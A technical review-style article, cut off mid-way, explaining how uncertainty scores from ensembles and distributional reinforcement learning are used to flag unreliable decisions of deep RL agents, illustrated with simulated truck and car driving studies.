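# Flagging Unreliable Decisions of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Uncertainty

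## What it means for an agent's decision to be unreliable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, and its agents play video games, move robots and drive vehicles in simulation. A trained agent outputs an action in every situation, including situations unlike any in its training, but the output doesn't show how reliable the action is. Since the late 2010s, researchers have worked on methods that compute an uncertainty score for each decision, flag the decision when the score is too high, and hand control to something safer.

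Whether a flag for unreliable decisions is useful depends on what it is meant to catch, and researchers use "uncertain" and "unreliable" to mean several different things.

### A truck at a junction

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, set up a driving problem that is small enough to carry the basic ideas. In their simulator a 12-metre truck approaches a junction where it must give way, and obstacles hide part of the crossing road. The state is the information on which the decision rests: here the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every visible vehicle within 200 metres. Once a second the agent picks one of three actions. "Stop" brings the truck to a halt at the line, "cruise" keeps the current speed, and "go" drives as if nothing were ahead. The reward is +10 for getting across and −10 for a collision or a very near miss. Every other second brings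 0. (The simulated cars ignore the truck, as most real drivers would not. The designers wanted enough crashes to tell one method from another.)

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95 in the junction problem, so each second of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards.

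As a made-up example, suppose the truck takes four seconds to cross if it goes now. The reward of 10 is worth 10 × 0.95⁴, or about 8.1. If the truck stops, waits for a clear view and finishes crossing eight seconds later, the reward is worth 10 × 0.95¹², or about 5.4. If going now has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a crash, its Q-value falls to 0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 8.1, or about 6.5. This is still more than 5.4, so an agent that maximises expected return will go.

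### How the agent learns

The agent has to estimate such values from experience. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one estimated Q-value per action. The method became famous in 2015 for beating people at Atari games, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard account of it. After each step the training program compares the network's estimate for the action just taken with a target:

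target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

Suppose the network rated "go" at 7.0. The truck goes, a second passes with no reward, and the best action in the new state has a rating of 8.6. The target is 0 + 0.95 × 8.6, about 8.2, so the program adjusts the network's weights to move the rating of "go" up from 7.0 towards 8.2. Over millions of such corrections, the ratings of earlier decisions come to reflect the rewards at the end of an episode. During training the agent also takes some actions at random, because otherwise it would never learn what the alternatives lead to.

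Two techniques keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past steps so that the program can train on random samples instead of consecutive, nearly identical steps. A target network, a copy of the main network that is frozen between occasional updates, supplies the next-state ratings. Without it, every correction to the main network would also change the target. The targets are still the network's own estimates, however, so an error in one state spreads to the states before it. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) cites this use of estimates as targets, together with the constantly shifting training data, as a reason uncertainty is especially hard to estimate in reinforcement learning.

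A policy-gradient agent's network instead outputs a probability for each action, say 80% "go" and 20% "stop", and training changes those probabilities directly. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays a whole episode, and training then makes each action in it more or less likely according to the return that followed. Most current versions add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good each state is, so that training makes an action more likely only if it did better than expected. The policy network itself does not estimate how good each action is.

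### Why there is no warning

A trained DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it always chooses one of its three actions, even when the Q-values are wrong. No return in the junction problem can exceed 10, yet if a strange state made the network output 212 for "go", the truck would go. Networks do produce such outputs. Murphy reproduces an illustration in which a small network, fitted to points inside a circle, gives wildly inflated values outside it. A normalising layer keeps the values within bounds, but they can still be wrong.

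Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also makes the problem worse, because every estimate contains some error and the highest one is disproportionately often an overestimate. In a textbook example that Murphy describes, one route ends with a reward of exactly 0, while the other leads to many options whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. A few lucky draws make the second route look better, and the learner may take it.

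Policy-gradient agents output action probabilities, but these don't reliably measure the agent's uncertainty. They add up to 1 in every state, including unfamiliar ones. A low probability for the chosen action may also mean only that two actions are equally good, as Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*. For example, if steering slightly left and slightly right of an obstacle work equally well, the agent should give them equal probabilities.

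### Score, threshold, response

Every flagging system adds a score, a threshold and a response to such an agent. The score is a number computed from the state and usually the proposed action. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system flags the decision and applies the response. In the junction study, the score is a variance, the threshold is a fixed limit on that variance, and the response is a fallback action in which the truck stops before the junction if it still can. If it can't, the truck follows the agent's choice, because a truck that braked at every flag would sometimes stop in the path of crossing traffic. Other systems may respond by pulling over and parking, calling a human, or switching to a baseline policy, which is an existing rule-based controller.

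A variance threshold, such as 4, is meaningful only for the task it was tuned for. The variance of returns is in squared units of reward, so doubling all the rewards quadruples every score while the driving stays the same. Hoel and colleagues accordingly note that their limits depend on the size of the rewards.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most scores are meant to measure either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or hidden facts in the environment, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data or a poor fit, and more training could reduce it. At the junction, the agent's uncertainty about whether a car is about to emerge from behind the obstacle is aleatoric. Its uncertainty about how to deal with a speeding driver is epistemic if it trained only on normal traffic.

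The junction study estimated aleatoric uncertainty from the spread of the predicted returns and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also estimates the two separately, using the variation between several output branches of one network for epistemic uncertainty and the variance among the worst predicted returns for aleatoric uncertainty.

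The boundary between the two kinds is not fixed, however. A coin toss counts as chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact motion could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the split makes sense only relative to a chosen model. In traffic, the driver of an approaching car has probably already decided whether to turn or go straight on. Hoel (2021), in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, treats such intentions as facts that the agent cannot observe directly. This is called partial observability, because the agent's observation leaves out part of the true state. For the truck, whose inputs are position, speed and heading, the intention behaves like a coin toss, and more training episodes don't change that. Adding the indicator lights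 as an input would remove some of this apparent chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though it is often called irreducible. A memory of the last few seconds can also help, since a car that has been slowing down is more likely to turn.

More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although it is usually defined as the reducible kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy problem. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, about which the first region carries no information. A learner predicting a label in the second region starts with one bit of uncertainty. No amount of data from the first region reduces it, but a single observation from the second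 removes it. The same problem arises at the junction if every training car drives at 15 metres per second or less and slow drivers reveal nothing about the behaviour of fast ones. Another million slow cars would then not reduce the agent's uncertainty about fast ones. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes, which is often the dangerous part for a deployed agent.

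Some researchers would drop the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" altogether. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that papers have attached several incompatible formulas to each word. They propose starting from the decision and the loss a mistake would cause, and defining uncertainty as the loss one expects even after choosing the best action given one's current beliefs. This expected loss equals the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is logarithmic. The labels can also mislead in practice. *Position* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which supposedly aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, although in theory this is what epistemic scores are for. The two terms are too well established to avoid, but a score's label is weak evidence of what the score responds to.

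### Four meanings of "unreliable"

One could object to an action on at least four grounds, and each can arise at the junction without the others.

**A decision can be unreliable because the situation is unfamiliar**, usually called out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations that occurred in training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates changes in what the agent observes, such as dirt on a camera lens, from changes in how the world works, such as altered gravity. Current benchmarks like *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, also use this meaning. What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the training method. Bykovets and colleagues argue that an agent that learns only from its latest behaviour can forget situations it met early on, making them unfamiliar again.

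In the junction study, no car exceeded 15 metres per second during training. When one approached at 23 metres per second, the unprotected agent drove out and was hit. A limit on the epistemic score prevented the crash. In this case, the unfamiliar state was also dangerous. If the same car had already passed the junction and was speeding away, the state would be just as unfamiliar, but driving out would be safe and clearly the right decision. A flag would correctly identify the state as unfamiliar, but its only effect would be to delay the agent.

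**The outcome depends on chance.** In light traffic, the 2021 agent learned to take the half-hidden junction at full speed unless it saw a car coming, and it crashed in 10.8% of test episodes. These episodes were familiar to the agent, and its policy was the best available by the measure the designers had set. A second agent, trained to maximise the average of the worse half of its returns, slowed down at the obstacle and crashed in only 0.1% of episodes, but took about eight seconds longer to cross. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, that delay multiplies the reward by 0.95⁸, or 0.66. If crossing earns +10 and a crash earns −10, full speed has the higher expected return as long as the risk of a crash stays below roughly 17%. More training would not have prevented these crashes, but different rewards or a different treatment of risk might have.

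**The action is worse than an available alternative.** Suppose the agent stops even though the road is empty and the view is clear in both directions. The situation is routine, nobody is in danger, and the truck will certainly get across a little later, but stopping is worth 5.4 when another action is worth 8.1. The difference between the return of a reference policy and the return of the agent's policy is called regret. Scores that measure spread won't necessarily rise when the agent makes this kind of mistake, since all the networks in a group may share the same wrong ranking and the predicted returns may be close together. Finding the mistake requires comparing the action with another one.

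**A failure is coming.** At 15 metres per second, with the simulator's braking limit of 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop. Suppose a car emerges from behind the obstacle when the truck is 20 metres from the line, and all three actions now end in a collision. The agent met many such situations in training, no action is better than the one it takes, and the outcome is no longer uncertain. The predicted returns are all close to −10, so their variance is close to zero. A score based on variance is therefore lowest when the crash is certain. A useful warning would have had to come at least 18 metres earlier, when the fallback action could still work and the crash was only a possibility.

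### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector's scores is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three decisions from unfamiliar (abnormal) situations have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four from familiar (normal) ones have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each unfamiliar case with each familiar one gives twelve pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four familiar scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.3 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

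The figure doesn't show where to set the threshold or how often a flag will be false. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three unfamiliar cases and, wrongly, one of the four familiar ones. If those rates held on a road where one decision in a hundred is unfamiliar, 1,200 decisions would produce 8 correct flags and 297 false ones.

The AUROC also depends on what the tester counts as abnormal. Suppose only two of the seven decisions ended in a crash: the unfamiliar one with a score of 0.9, and a familiar gamble with a score of 0.2. If the tester counts crashes as the abnormal cases, there are ten pairs, and the detector ranks six of them correctly. The AUROC drops from 0.75 to 0.60 with the same scores.

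## Disagreement among several value networks

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that training has left unresolved. One way to estimate it is to train several value networks separately and measure the spread of their estimates, which is called ensemble disagreement. If ten networks that started from different random weights all estimate the value of "go" at about 8, the data probably determine that value. If their estimates range from 2 to 14, they depend more on chance differences between training runs than on the data. Researchers still use ensemble disagreement as the standard for judging newer methods for value networks.

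### Building the ensemble

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) designed the version of the ensemble that most driving studies use. They wanted to improve exploration, which is how an agent chooses what to try during training. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) then used the same ensemble to flag unreliable decisions by a simulated truck.

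The program starts by creating K pairs of networks with random weights, where K is usually 10. In each pair, training adjusts one network, f, and leaves the other, p, as it is. The Q-value of ensemble member k is the sum of the two:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

The fixed network p is the random prior, and the number β sets how much it counts.

Each member also has its own replay buffer. After every step, the program independently stores the step in each member's buffer with probability 0.5. A step ends up in about five of ten buffers, and any two members have about half their data in common. This kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, imitates collecting several data sets when there is only one.

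At the start of each training episode, the program picks one member at random, and that member chooses every action until the episode ends. If three members of ten rate "go" highest, the agent tries going in roughly three episodes of ten, and the outcome confirms or corrects those three ratings. Keeping the same member for a whole episode lets the agent follow a plan that earns a reward only after many steps. Osband and colleagues tested this on a task of N steps that gives a reward only if the agent moves right every time, with a small penalty per move. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes, or about 10^18 for 60 steps. An ensemble of 20 networks with priors learned the task in a number of episodes that grew roughly with the cube of N. Without priors, the ensemble failed on the larger versions.

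Each member learns by the DQN rule, using its own buffer and target network. After training, the agent no longer picks a member at random. It acts on the average of the K estimates, and their spread is the uncertainty score.

### Why the members agree on familiar inputs

Suppose the correct value of an action in a common state is 8. The first member's prior contributes +3 and the second's contributes −2. Training adjusts each f until its sum with the prior is 8, so the first f learns to output 5 and the second 10. In a state that never occurred in training, the priors contribute −1 and +4, and neither f has been trained to compensate. If the first f outputs 5.5 and the second 9, the members' values are 4.5 and 13.

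The bootstrap alone can't guarantee this difference, because it only resamples existing data. If every observed reward was zero, every resampled data set contains only zero rewards, and the whole ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. Osband and colleagues added the priors for this reason. They also proved that for linear models with Gaussian noise, random priors combined with suitably noisy data reproduce exact Bayesian inference, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence. No such proof exists for deep networks, where the support for the method is experimental.

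When a state appears in only a handful of training episodes, each f gets little training to cancel its prior there, so the networks still disagree somewhat, though less than on unseen states. This makes the score useful for detecting states that are rare in the training data as well as those absent from it.

### Uncertainty inherited from later states

A Q-value can be uncertain even where the current state is routine, because a later one is not. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, worked out how uncertainty passes backwards from later states to earlier ones. With discounting, in the form that Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use, the equation is:

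u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² × (expected u at the next state and action)

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which covers this step's reward and the next state. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that the solution u is at least the variance of the Q-value given the data, if rewards are bounded and no state recurs within an episode.

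A truck's next few decisions may be routine but lead, six steps (three seconds) later, to an encounter with a strange car, where data is scarce and the local uncertainty is 4. With γ = 0.95, the uncertainty now is 4 × 0.95⁶, or about 2.9, so the score is already high while there is still time to brake. This works only if some training episodes led to such an encounter. Otherwise, the value of the earlier state does not reflect it, and disagreement can rise only when the car comes into view.

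The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations would exaggerate the uncertainty of long plans. For example, ten independent rewards with a variance of 0.1 each have a total variance of 1, and so a standard deviation of 1, but their individual standard deviations of about 0.316 add up to 3.16. In an experiment with a ten-step chain, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that an agent that added standard deviations took much longer to discover that the other, shorter route was better.

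An ensemble carries uncertainty back to earlier states without computing the equation, as long as each member trains on its own target. Suppose five members estimate the value of the best action in the next state as 14, 6, 11, 8 and 16, and the agent gets no reward for reaching that state. With γ = 0.95, their targets for the current action are 13.3, 5.7, 10.5, 7.6 and 15.2, so nearly all of the spread remains. If all five trained on the average target instead, they would all learn 10.5, and the disagreement would disappear one step before the uncertain state.

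### From disagreement to a flag

In the highway study, each action's score is the coefficient of variation of the members' Q-values, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The agent discards every action whose score exceeds the threshold and takes the remaining action with the highest mean Q-value. If no actions remain, it takes the fallback action.

In a made-up example, five networks give action A values of 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.2, and action B values of 14, 6, 11, 8 and 16. A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so its ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.014. B has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 3.7, so its ratio is 0.335. With a threshold of 0.02, the agent rejects B despite its higher mean and takes A, as the designers intended.

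The ratio has a flaw, however. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.09 from the reward of every step in a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99. All returns fall by 0.09 / (1 − 0.99) = 9, whatever the agent does. The best policy is the same as before, and so is the disagreement among the networks. But the mean is now smaller, and the ratios change:

| Shift of all values | Mean and ratio of A | Mean and ratio of B | Result at a threshold of 0.02 |
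|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10, 0.014 | 11, 0.335 | takes A |
| −9 | 1, 0.14 | 2, 1.84 | rejects both, uses the fallback |
| −12 | −2, −0.07 | −1, −3.7 | accepts both, takes B |

The last row shows the dangerous case, a negative mean. The ratio is then also negative and always below a positive threshold, so the test passes the action however widely the networks disagree. Taking the absolute value of the mean would fix this, but the ratio would still become very large whenever the mean was close to zero.

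In 2021, Hoel and colleagues applied the threshold to the variance instead. Such shifts don't affect the variance, but unlike the ratio, it changes when the designer rescales the rewards. Dividing the standard deviation by the range of returns seen in training would avoid both problems.

### Two driving studies from 2020

The highway study simulated a 16-metre truck with a top speed of 25 metres per second on a one-way, three-lane road with 25 cars, whose preferred speeds ranged from 15 to 35 metres per second. The truck could brake mildly, hold its speed or accelerate mildly while keeping its lane or changing to either side. It could also brake hard, which was the fallback action. After about four million training steps, the ratio of the chosen action settled near 0.01 in ordinary test traffic, with little variation, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02.

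They then tested the trained agent in traffic situations it had never encountered. With an oncoming vehicle on the one-way road, the ratio was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another test, a vehicle was stopped 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, while slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and hit it. The ensemble also gave the highest average value to keeping the same speed, but as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the ratio rose above the threshold and the truck braked hard. At that braking rate, the truck needs about 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so it had ample room.

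In the third test, a car approached from behind in the neighbouring lane at 55 metres per second, while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The DQN agent pulled out and caused a crash. The ensemble also rated the lane change highest, but with a ratio above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a ratio of about 0.015, so the truck did that and overtook once the fast car had passed.

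The margin in this last case looks thin. With only ten networks, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the members' errors are independent and roughly normal, it typically varies by about a quarter from one trained ensemble to the next, which is as much as the gap between 0.02 and 0.025, so a second ensemble might have allowed the lane change. The stopped car and the speeding car were also easy to recognise as abnormal, since a one-line rule checking that every car was moving at 15 to 35 metres per second would have caught both.

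The safer ensemble took 72 hours to train, twice the DQN agent's 36 hours on the same desktop computer. The ensemble has ten networks, but their updates could run in parallel, so training did not take ten times as long.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the method to a car that must get through an intersection with up to four other vehicles. Four times a second the agent decides whether to go ahead, give way or follow one of the others. The reward is +1 for reaching the far side and −1 for a collision, with small deductions for jerky driving. In familiar traffic the ratio averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set the threshold at 0.2. This is ten times the highway threshold because the truck on the highway earned up to 1 point every second. Its Q-values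 could therefore approach 100, and the same absolute disagreement produced a much smaller ratio.

The trained agent still had occasional collisions in familiar traffic. In one of them it failed to brake in time, and the ratio rose sharply as it was making the mistake. When Hoel and colleagues switched the flag on for all the test episodes, every collision disappeared. This result matters more than the ones with strange vehicles, because no check on speeds would have found these cases. The study's explanation is the one given above for rare states, that too few updates had reached them for the members to converge.

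Two things weaken the result. The test set had only 100 episodes, and an agent that crashes in 1% of episodes has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 without a crash. The ratio may also have risen because the mean Q-value fell, rather than because the networks disagreed more. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mean falls towards zero as a collision becomes more likely, which raises the ratio even if the spread stays the same. The study reports only the ratio, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from a larger spread and how much from a lower mean. A flag that reacts to a falling mean may still prevent crashes, but it would stop working once the mean turned negative.

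In training, the other vehicles had preferred speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. In the unfamiliar cases, they drove at fixed speeds of up to 20. The flag prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the share of episodes with at least one flag grew as speeds got further from the training range. At 20 metres per second, the ensemble and the DQN agent both overestimated their chances of crossing first. The ratio passed 0.2 for all actions just as the car reached the last stretch where it could still stop, and the fallback, which could brake harder than the agent's own actions allowed, stopped the car.

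### UBOOD and the comparison with dropout

Hoel's studies measured collisions, whereas earlier work had tested only whether disagreement separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half, then tested them with the two sides swapped. They compared ensembles with dropout, a technique that needs less computation because it switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the output changes from pass to pass. The ensembles showed higher uncertainty on the swapped version throughout training, and random priors widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher on the original version. Osband and colleagues had already identified a likely reason in 2018, that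 with a fixed dropout rate the spread does not shrink when the same data are repeated many times.

The follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), presented UBOOD, which added an automatic threshold set at the mean uncertainty over the training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, this threshold flags about 16% of familiar decisions, which is far too many for a vehicle that decides several times a second.

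The experiments gradually shifted the start and goal positions in a grid, and the landing pad in a simulated moon landing. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfamiliar cases that get a flag, and has a maximum of 1. For large shifts, ensembles reached 0.958 on the grid and 0.903 on the landing task. For the smallest shift on the grid, their score fell as low as 0.674. Flagging every decision would score 0.67 if familiar and unfamiliar cases were equally common, so the detector was close to useless there. The labelling partly explains the low score, because everything in the shifted grid was labelled unfamiliar, though about two thirds of its combinations of start and goal columns had also occurred in training. Dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74 on the grid, with no clear relation to the size of the shift.

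UBOOD also provided early evidence that the uncertainty score is related to performance. As the shifts grew, the ensemble's uncertainty rose and the agent's return fell. With dropout, uncertainty dropped sharply between two settings even though the return also fell.

### Newer estimates of value uncertainty

Work since 2025 has kept the idea of disagreement and tried to measure it more exactly and with less computation. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) replaces the ensemble with a single model and uses its prediction error as the score. For infinitely wide networks, this error equals the variance of an ensemble, and in experiments the method performed about as well as large ensembles with a fraction of the computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes plain ensembles mainly for the computation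 they require. It addresses offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed data set without acting, and uses disagreement as a penalty during training so that the policy avoids poorly known actions from the outset.

A separate score for each action can also mislead. Suppose five networks rate "go" at 14, 6, 11, 8 and 16, and "stop" at 12, 4, 9, 6 and 14. Both actions have a large spread and fail the ratio test. Yet every network rates "go" exactly 2 higher, so they agree on the choice and disagree only about how good the situation is. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps this information by treating each network's values for all actions as one list and building a set of plausible lists from the ensemble. The method uses these sets to train cautious policies, but a flag could also use them to check whether the best action differs across the plausible lists.

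In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the random priors. Each member's target contains the prior's value in the next state, and its estimate contains the prior's value in the current one. The trainable network f therefore learns as if the reward included the prior's discounted next value minus its current value. If the prior is 3 now and −2 one step later, and the discount factor is 0.95, f is trained as if a step with no reward had a reward of 0.95 × (−2) − 3 = −4.9. In principle f can learn to cancel this extra term exactly, but in practice the term acts as noise, which spreads from state to state through the targets.

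Their remedy uses separate networks, one for the reward, one for cancelling the prior and one for carrying the remaining uncertainty back in time. On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, this made the score better at identifying rarely visited states and at tracking the actual error in the values. With the usual training, uncertainty was nearly the same in frequently and rarely visited states. On a harder task, a simulated running cheetah, the score improved only with priors that vary slowly enough. Hoel's ensembles used the usual training, so part of the measured spread may have been this kind of noise.

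### When the networks agree and are wrong

The most serious failure occurs when all the networks make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state. For example, five networks might be trained on cars moving at about 10 metres per second. The time until a car arrives then depends almost entirely on its distance, so each network can predict well without using speed. If a car appears 60 metres away at 20 metres per second, it will arrive in three seconds, but every network gives "go" a value of about 8, as if the car were six seconds away. Different starting weights and data samples do not help, because none of the samples shows that speed matters. The random priors may preserve some disagreement, but only if they vary with speed and training has not cancelled that variation.

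Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed how easily the cancelling happens by training networks on a curve with data in three clusters. Between the clusters, both a plain ensemble and one with the usual priors gave wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The usual prior networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data, so fitting them at the clusters also determined their values in the gaps. Priors built from random waves, which vary more from place to place, kept the uncertainty high in the gaps.

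The same study tested the three designs on eight standard data sets, after removing the middle third of the data along one input. Each design had to distinguish familiar points from removed points where the prediction was badly wrong. The AUROC was 0.734 for the plain ensemble, 0.749 with the usual priors and 0.844 with wave-like priors. But the plain ensemble's uncertainty score correlated most strongly with the size of the error, at 0.30 against 0.18 for both kinds of prior. A detector can get better at recognising unfamiliar inputs while getting worse at ranking predictions by how wrong they are, and the ranking would matter more to a driver.

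Evidence from outside reinforcement learning suggests that ensemble members can share errors in more than small examples. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process data arranged as points and links, such as sensors along roads. Independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they still agreed on shifted inputs where their errors grew. It is not yet clear whether value networks for driving become as similar. Their moving targets and separate buffers add some variety, but members with the same design and inputs could easily make the same errors.

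Young gives a theoretical reason to distrust the size of the disagreement even where the networks do disagree. For a linear model with more inputs than data points, trained from random starting weights, the ensemble's variance at a new point depends on the size of those weights. Halving them cuts the variance to a quarter, even though the data are the same. The factor β has a similar role away from the data in Hoel's ensembles, and both studies used values found by informal search, 50 for the highway and 1 for the intersection. Tuning the threshold on familiar traffic can compensate for some of this arbitrariness, but it can't help where the networks don't disagree. High disagreement is therefore good evidence that the data did not determine a value, while low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the value is right.

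The networks can also agree on an accurate value for an action that sometimes makes the truck crash. Each network learns an average return, and with enough data these averages converge even when individual outcomes vary widely. At the half-hidden junction, ten well-trained networks would agree on the value of driving at full speed, because the average already includes the occasional crashes.

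## The spread of predicted returns

An action with a Q-value of 6.5 can return 6.5 every time, or it can return 8.1 nine times in ten and −8.1 the tenth time, which is roughly the gamble the truck takes when it passes the obstacle at full speed. Distributional reinforcement learning distinguishes these cases by training a network to predict the return distribution, meaning the probability of each possible return, rather than only the mean. The spread of that distribution can then serve as a score for aleatoric uncertainty.

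### Learning quantiles

DQN moves a single predicted return towards a target, while a distributional agent moves a whole distribution of returns towards a target distribution. The target is the next state's distribution with every return multiplied by γ and the reward added. For example, suppose the best next action leads to a return of +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. If the current step brings no reward and γ is 0.95, the target is +9.5 with probability 0.9 and −9.5 with probability 0.1.

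A network can't output a probability for every possible return, so the designer has to choose a summary of the distribution. C51, an influential method from 2017, fixes a set of possible returns and learns a probability for each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) instead fixes the probabilities and trains the network to output the corresponding returns, called quantiles. The return falls below the quantile at fraction τ with probability τ, so the quantile at 0.5 is the median, and the worst 5% of returns fall below the quantile at 0.05.

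The training program learns a quantile by penalising errors unequally:

loss = τ × (target − estimate) if the estimate is too low

loss = (1 − τ) × (estimate − target) if the estimate is too high

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assigns the weights this way. The 2017 paper has the same formula, but its verbal description swaps the two weights.

Suppose τ = 0.05 and the estimate for the gamble between 8.1 and −8.1 starts at 0. Nine in ten outcomes are above the estimate and push it up with a weight of 0.05, while one in ten is below and pushes it down with a weight of 0.95. The average push is 0.045 up and 0.095 down, so the estimate falls until it reaches −8.1. With τ = 0.5, the average push is 0.45 up and 0.05 down, so the estimate rises to 8.1. In general, the pushes balance where a fraction τ of the outcomes is below the estimate.

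An implicit quantile network, which Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, takes τ as an extra input. Given a state and a fraction, it outputs the return at that fraction for each action. Feeding it random fractions between 0 and 1 produces random draws from the predicted distribution, and the average of many draws is the Q-value. In training, the program draws several fractions for the current state and several for the next, and computes an error for every pair:

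error = reward + γ × (return at τ′ in the next state) − (return at τ in the current state)

The truck study used 32 fractions on each side, so each stored step gave 1,024 comparisons. The method reached a median score of 218% of the human level on 57 Atari games, compared with 79% for DQN, even though it still chose actions by their mean predicted return.

The learned distribution would be approximate even with unlimited training. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that implicit quantile networks share a limitation of all quantile methods. A finite set of quantiles for the next states does not contain enough information to calculate the same quantiles for the current state. For instance, if the truck may end up in either of two states, the median return from its current state depends on more than the medians of those two. The resulting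 errors pass backwards through the targets, as errors in Q-values do.

### Training the agent to be cautious

An agent can use the distribution to choose actions by a measure other than the mean return. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of returns, which equals the ordinary mean when α = 1. To estimate CVaR, an implicit quantile network only needs to draw its quantile fractions between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1.

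In the example, stopping and waiting always returns 5.4, while going returns 6.5 on average. The worst half of the returns from going is the 10% that end at −8.1 and another 40% at 8.1, so its mean is (0.1 × (−8.1) + 0.4 × 8.1) / 0.5, or about 4.9. An agent that maximises the overall mean therefore goes, but an agent with α = 0.5 waits, because 4.9 is less than 5.4. The agent switches from waiting to going when α rises above about 0.6.

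Such caution has uneven effects in other tasks. When Dabney and colleagues had agents maximise the mean of the worst tenth of returns in six Atari games, scores improved markedly in two games and fell somewhat in two others. They suggested that risk aversion may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, but left the question open.

The agent also needs new training for every value of α. One shortcut is to train an ordinary agent and apply CVaR to its finished distributions. Bernhard and colleagues did this in a 2019 driving study, and collisions fell. Hoel and colleagues use a problem with two decisions to show how the shortcut can fail. The agent first chooses between a certain return of 0 and moving on. If it moves on, it chooses between a certain 1 and a gamble with a higher mean but a bad lower tail. A cautious agent should move on and take the certain 1. But the ordinary agent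 would take the gamble, so its distribution for moving on includes the gamble's losses. Applying CVaR to that distribution makes moving on look worse than 0, so the agent takes the 0.

### Flagging a single decision

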